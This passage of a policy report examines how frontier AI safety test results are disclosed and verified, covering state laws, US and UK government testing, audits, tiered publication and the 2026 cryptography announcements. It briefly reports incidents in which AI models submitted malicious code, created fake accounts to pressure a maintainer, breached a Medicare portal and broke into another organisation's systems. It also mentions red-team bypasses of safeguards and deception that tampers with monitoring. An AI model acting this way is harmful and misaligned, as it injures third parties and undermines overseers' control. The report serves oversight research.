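Employees can fill some of the gaps. Developers cannot legally stop or punish staff who manage the risk of critical incidents for taking serious concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. This protection does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators, so it would probably not apply to messages like those at issue in OpenAI's dismissals, although other employment laws might.

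The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on January 1, 2027. The report will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers may learn that developers are having more accidents but not which developers are having them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law than the earlier text was. The grounds for redaction are much the same as in California, and companies must likewise explain their redactions and keep the originals for five years. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency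 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, which could eventually make it a stronger regulator than California's.

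New York lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits before finalizing the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits check whether a company is complying with the law, but they don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It is therefore too early to tell whether a legal duty produces better evidence than the reviews companies have arranged for themselves.

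The lawmakers behind all three laws don't think state reporting is enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked developers to agree on a limit on the pace of AI development that third parties could verify. They expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act.

### Testing by the US government

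The federal government asks companies for models rather than reports. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for review before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval. It directs the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking models, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. Classified tests have an advantage because officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that no company or university could put in a public test.

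Under the order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. METR needed eleven weeks to assess how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Officials could run standard question sets in 30 days, but would struggle to organise a careful volunteer trial unless they had already prepared it.

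NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's promise of confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for companies. In practice, the secrecy has covered the testing rules as well as the models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gave August 1 as the deadline for designing the testing framework. The White House finished it by about then but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore could not find out what standards the government was asking companies to meet.

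Neither the companies nor the government has to release the results or even say who took part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The public cannot tell from his remark whether government testers shared OpenAI's concern that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, rejected that concern or never examined the question.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. In July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government was telling them, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. The government could publish the general standards without exposing any company's trade secrets and still withhold the classified questions.

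### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

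This could improve companies' internal oversight, which was weak in most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. But none of the four layers includes reporting to the government or the public, so officials might not find out when an auditor tells the board that a model has crossed a threshold.

The signatories can also choose their own methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

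### Britain's loss of early access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has usually had access to them before release, but in September 2026 it did not get early access to several. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic excluded the institute from pre-release testing for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

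Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The companies did not confirm this to ITPro. If the report is right, the request may only have delayed the institute's access, but a company that releases a model soon after the American tests leaves no time for British tests before release.

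The institute kept some access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and De Zoete said it was in daily contact with companies, including Anthropic. But the episode shows that a government relying on voluntary access can lose its evidence because of another government's decision, whatever the company prefers.

The loss matters to the public because the institute publishes some of its work, including work that reflects badly on it. In October it released *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. In December it published evidence that leading models were becoming harder to monitor.

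### A government study that never appeared

A government can also withhold results for reasons unrelated to security or trade secrets. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a tool that generates video avatars.

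The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For instance, when they asked in Russian or Gujarati, Llama explained how to join terrorist groups. They also found that parts of the agency's risk framework were too vague to use. The agency never published the finished report.

People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said that publishing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. One participant suspected that the new administration's opposition to diversity policies was to blame. The agency declined to comment, so the evidence for the motive comes from a few mostly anonymous people.

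The study was not mainly about catastrophic abilities, and not all the systems were at the frontier. Company representatives attended the event, so at least some developers could have fixed the faults. But customers, other researchers and developers who did not attend missed the findings. In July 2025, the administration's own AI plan called for the same kind of testing, and the agencies carrying it out could have learned from the unpublished report.

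### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare data portal in June 2026. Officials learned of the breach only in September and told the public the same month. According to Information Age, the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A reporting deadline like the EU's five days or New York's 72 hours might have shortened the delay. California's 15-day rule might not have applied, because SB 53 mostly limits critical incidents to those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

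Even a broad rule has two weaknesses. First, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic took from January to August to discover that a model had broken into another organisation's systems, so a deadline could not have made it report the incident sooner. Second, a report may go to the wrong government. California can forward an incident report to its legislature, governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments, even when one of them is the victim.

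### What a subpoena can add

Regulators can compel companies to hand over information. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC relied on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

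Companies take such demands seriously. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena can also produce records that a summary leaves out, such as those of an abandoned test or an internal disagreement about a threshold. But the documents go to the agency, and the public may see them only if the agency brings a case or publishes its findings.

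A regulator also has to know about an incident before it can ask about it. The European requests followed incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced, and the American investigation began the same summer. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that no independent institution would have discovered those incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This claim is too strong for the Hugging Face attack, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. The claim is more convincing for Anthropic's break-ins, which nobody detected at the time.

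Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification, so he is not a neutral observer. Licensed verifiers could look for problems that no company had announced, which an agency responding to news reports can't do reliably.

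Public statements also give regulators something to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission shows that a company deceived consumers by comparing what the company told them with what it knew. If a company gave its evaluation results only to regulators and told the public nothing, the agency would have much less to compare.

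## Ways to publish part of a result

A company that keeps its full results private can still publish enough for outsiders to check part of its conclusion. Several designs aim to do this without helping attackers or rival developers. They differ in who decides what stays secret and in whether anyone outside the company could detect a weak test.

### Sorting biological results into tiers

One of the more detailed schemes comes from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information from a biological evaluation into three tiers. A dagger marks items that may move to a different tier depending on the result.

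| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, the type of test, the participants' background, the models tested†, sample tasks†, the method of analysis†, the main findings†, full results on public benchmarks, and the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | The full account of the threat†, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results†, and an outline of the elicitation† |
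| 3 | The developer and a few others who need the information, such as evaluators or security agencies | Specific weaknesses in the model†, training data and private test questions |

Readers of the imagined volunteer trial would learn the novices' level of training, how both groups did and the study's known weaknesses, but not the laboratory steps. They might not see much of the company's reasoning either, because the detailed interpretation belongs to tier 2. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies did not explain how they got from scores to verdicts, and a company could follow the tiers exactly and still explain very little.

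Elicitation is also in tier 2. Many experts wanted companies to publish it, but the Frontier Model Forum found no consensus. The Forum suggests that a company could publish the number of hours its testers spent, or general principles such as letting the model use tools.

The tiers protect against attackers much more than against rivals. Other developers can belong to the trusted networks, so a competitor might receive detailed methods withheld from the public. The companies behind the scheme were evidently willing to consider sharing this much about biology. They might be less willing to share tests of AI research ability, where the methods are worth more commercially.

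When a model crosses a threshold, a company may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts told the Forum that a company should publish more than usual when it claims its model lacks an ability. Such a result contains less dangerous detail to leak, and outsiders have more reason to check the claim. This is sensible, but it lets the company classify its own information after seeing the result. A company could limit abuse by assigning each item to a tier before the test and telling readers if it later moved an item.

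The Forum worries that a published detail could enable misuse by helping an attacker directly or by drawing attention to a danger that few people had considered. It therefore advises against singling out a model that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. It makes an exception for models already on the market, where outside experts may be able to help fix the problem. Under that exception, Bowen and colleagues could still have named GPT-4o.

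The Forum gives no example of an attacker using a published evaluation. This is only weak evidence that publishing is safe, because attackers rarely reveal their sources, but supporters of secrecy should have to meet the same standard of evidence as its critics. The case for caution is strong for a laboratory protocol, which would clearly help an attacker, but much weaker for a score.

### Third-party statements and sample questions

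STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lets a company replace sensitive details with a statement from an independent body that has seen them, such as a government AI institute.

The value of a third-party statement depends on its wording. A reviewer could write that it received a test's 200 questions, that the questions match the company's description, or that the results support the company's conclusion. Only the last would let readers rely on the conclusion without seeing the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues require a statement "relevant to this information", which could cover any of the three. The company also chooses the reviewer and decides what is too sensitive to publish.

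A redacted sample question can show readers what a test requires. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the name of a virus and about a thousand words of laboratory instructions. Readers can still see that the model had to write a complete protocol and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. A company could mislead readers by choosing an unusually hard question, so STREAM gives full marks only if the company says whether the sample is representative. An outside body could prevent this by drawing the question at random.

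Other evaluators can use the remaining questions without making them public. The Forum suggests developers could share such tests with one another through trusted networks. This would show whether others can reproduce a result, but it would also help rivals compare themselves with one another.

A company can also make a statement to the reviewer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI revealed very little by doing this, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

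### Publishing only the verdict

The simplest option is to publish whether a model crossed a threshold but not its score. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of Bowen and colleagues' argument, recommends that companies publish at least this much, using a threshold they set beforehand, with raw scores as a further step.

A company that publishes only whether a model scored above or below a line could move the line after seeing the result. To prevent this, it can register the line with an outside body before the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test, so the company registers that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A score above the line would prove little by itself and would lead to more tests.

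Even when the threshold is fixed, reporting only whether a model crossed it hides how far the score was from it. A model that scored 59 percent would look the same as one that scored 20 percent, although the first might cross the threshold after a few weeks of further training. Without the score, rivals and outsiders alike learn little from the result.

### Publishing later

The Forum says a company could reveal a specific weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. Without a fixed date, the company could put off publication indefinitely by delaying the repair. Delay works well for secrets that quickly lose their value, such as how far ahead a developer is, but poorly for a pathogen recipe, which will be just as dangerous in a year. A result published 12 months late also cannot help anyone challenge the model's release.

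Readers of a delayed report also need to know that the company hasn't rewritten it in the meantime. The company can prove this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single character produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text. A company could publish the hash on the day it releases the model and the document a year later, and anyone could check that the two match.

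A hash may not keep text secret unless it includes a salt, a string of random characters that makes guessing impractical. In November 2026, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted an unsalted hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper, and someone had worked out the title by the next morning, according to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

Test results would be even easier to guess than a title. In the imagined trial, each group of twenty could have anywhere from 0 to 20 successes, so there are only 21 × 21 = 441 possible results. A rival could hash all of them in less than a second and find the match. A salt prevents this guessing, but the hash still proves only that the document existed when the hash was published. A company could still register a false result, or register several versions and later reveal the most flattering one, unless it had to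 account for every hash it published.

### What a reviewer's access can support

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators of a model. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Access level | What the evaluator gets | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, including versions without refusal training; its written reasoning; basic facts about its training and safeguards; the company's assertions about its own tests; at least 20 business days | A claim that the evaluator found no obvious dangerous ability |
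| AL2 | The ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities it gives to each possible next word; a detailed description of the company's tests | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do |
| AL3 | The model's internal workings; full internal reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | A check of the company's reported results, and the best chance of finding hidden abilities |

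Evaluators at AL1 can only prompt the model and read its answers. They can't try every prompt, so their result depends heavily on how well they choose. Fine-tuning at AL2 can bring out abilities that prompting misses, but it also creates material that would be dangerous if misused, such as the data used to make the model cooperate. Sharing word probabilities is also risky, because an evaluator might use them to work out the model's size and design.

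Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can see. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2 access. In practice, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the deepest access on a model whose weights were private.

A good test of one model may reveal little about the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a company can justify.

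| Audit level | Time and cost | Main evidence | A claim it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to the model, some documents, the company's own statements | The auditor found no sign that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of some company tests, staff interviews, records of decisions | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
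| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to everything, with continuous monitoring | The company has had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that tampers with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

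Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible but might be in 2027 with enough investment. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which included about fifteen interviews, look closest to AAL-2.

The costs are small for a company with billions in revenue. Deciding who should pay is harder, because an auditor that depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. At AAL-3 the money must come from someone else, but at the lower levels, which are the only ones available now, Brundage and colleagues accept weaker protections, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and limiting how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain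 work from the proposal.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish shortened or redacted audit reports, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would receive the full version. They want the public report to state the audit level, so that readers know how much deception the auditor could have caught.

### A test just below the threshold

A worked example with invented figures shows how these designs compare. A company has a private test of 200 questions about virology experiments, and it has registered in advance that a score below 60 percent rules out dangerous ability. It tests what it calls a "low-refusal" version of its model. The model answers 114 questions correctly, or 57 percent, and the company declares it below the threshold.

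But the model refused to answer 16 of the questions, and the company marked those as wrong. On the questions it did answer, its score was:

114 ÷ (200 − 16) = 62 percent

If the model would have done equally well on the other 16, it belongs above the line. Suppose also that a skilled tester could raise the score to 68 percent by fine-tuning the model, which the company never tried.

| | Full publication | Tiered publication | Bare statement |
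|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Sees every question and answer, and could spot the refusals | Sees the 57 percent, the 60 percent line, one redacted question and the words "low-refusal"; could not spot the refusals | Sees only that the model is below the threshold |
| A regulator | Sees the same as the public | Also sees the detailed analysis, and could spot the refusals if it covers them | Sees only the statement, unless the law entitles it to more |
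| A reviewer with AL2 access | Could spot the refusals and find the 68 percent | Could do the same, under an agreement | Could do the same, but the public might never hear of it |
| A rival | Could spot the refusals and run the same test on its own model | Could spot the refusals only if the company shares the detailed analysis with it | Learns almost nothing |

Publishing the full result lets readers see the refusals, but it also gives attackers 200 questions with answers and ruins the test for later models. Publishing only the bare statement avoids both problems, but readers cannot see the mistake.

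Tiered publication could fix most of this with one extra number. If the company published that the model refused 16 questions, any reader could work out the 62 percent, and attackers and rivals would gain little. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticised Anthropic for not clearly defining "low-refusal" in its reports on Claude 3 and 3.5, and a count of refusals would provide much of that definition.

A regulator who sees only a small sample of transcripts might also miss the refusals. The EU's Code of Practice gives the AI Office at least five random transcripts from each test, but five from this test would have only a 34 percent chance of including at least one refusal. Twenty would have an 83 percent chance, so it matters that officials can ask for more.

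No form of publication would reveal the 68 percent until someone runs the better test, because the company has no such result. A reviewer at AL1 could use a version of the model that never refuses and would probably get about 62 percent, but would need AL2 to fine-tune the model. The reviewer could then state publicly that the model exceeds the threshold under stronger elicitation, without describing the questions or the technique. If the company couldn't block that statement, the public would learn more from it than from the company's full report.

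The 57 percent result was also close in its own right. With only 200 questions, a model whose true success rate was exactly 60 percent would score 57 percent or lower about one time in five. Readers could calculate this from a tiered report that gave the number of questions, but they could not know from the bare statement that the result was close.

### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography,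 which can withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already warned on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would require a quantum computer.

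| Claim | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | A second government called the discovery valid, but did not say whether it had checked the mathematics itself |
| There is no immediate threat | Both governments agreed, but neither published evidence that would let outsiders judge |
| The companies told the US government "promptly" | Nothing, because they withheld the dates |
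| They will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | Outsiders will be able to check public websites, but not internal systems |

The British confirmation works like a third-party statement. It makes it much less likely that the discovery was invented or exaggerated, and the companies had no say in choosing the NCSC. But the NCSC may have relied on the Americans' analysis, in which case its confirmation adds little to the American statement.

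Outsiders could act without the secret details, since the advice was to adopt existing standards, but they needed those details to know how fast to move. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its 2031 target for the highest-priority work, and Whitehouse called its timetable "sufficient", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The companies may face greater risks than most organisations, but nobody without access to the findings can tell which deadline is right for their own systems.

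The secret was also hard to keep. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet security company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that when someone asked Prince what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography". Both are among the most widely used systems. Zvi notes that Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. This doesn't prove that P-256 is weak, but people who know of a flaw can hardly replace the flawed system without others noticing. Other AI developers all learned from the announcement, whatever it concealed, that models could find such weaknesses.

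Anthropic was much more open about a different cryptographic discovery, a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies two of the new post-quantum standards. It shared the work with outside cryptographers on November 16, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, and published four papers two weeks later. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that a group of 21 cryptographers reviewed the main result.

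Outsiders could then calculate the danger. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM and a member of the group, said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). No conceivable computer could come close to performing that many operations. Nobody could do a similar calculation for the weaknesses announced in December.

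The two-week delay gave rumours of a catastrophic breakthrough time to spread. By November 26 they had reached the journal *Nature*, according to *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026). The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the secret for causing unnecessary panic. Knodel thought the commentators should have waited. A short, dated notice saying that experts were reviewing a theoretical result might have calmed people without revealing the attack. Eurasia Review recommends notices of this kind.

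The dangerous discovery received almost no public check, although the harmless one was checked thoroughly. The Forum's tiers would often have the same effect, because the public would see the least about the most alarming results. The cryptographers' group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. This might help in both cases, because a list of failed attacks would reveal no working method and would let outsiders judge whether "we found no weakness" followed a serious search.

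Consulting a government on disclosure also makes it harder to know who is withholding what. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. In their joint statement, the companies defended such research and did not mention a request to stop. Readers could not tell whether the NSA had made the request, whether the companies had refused it, or which omissions the government had suggested.
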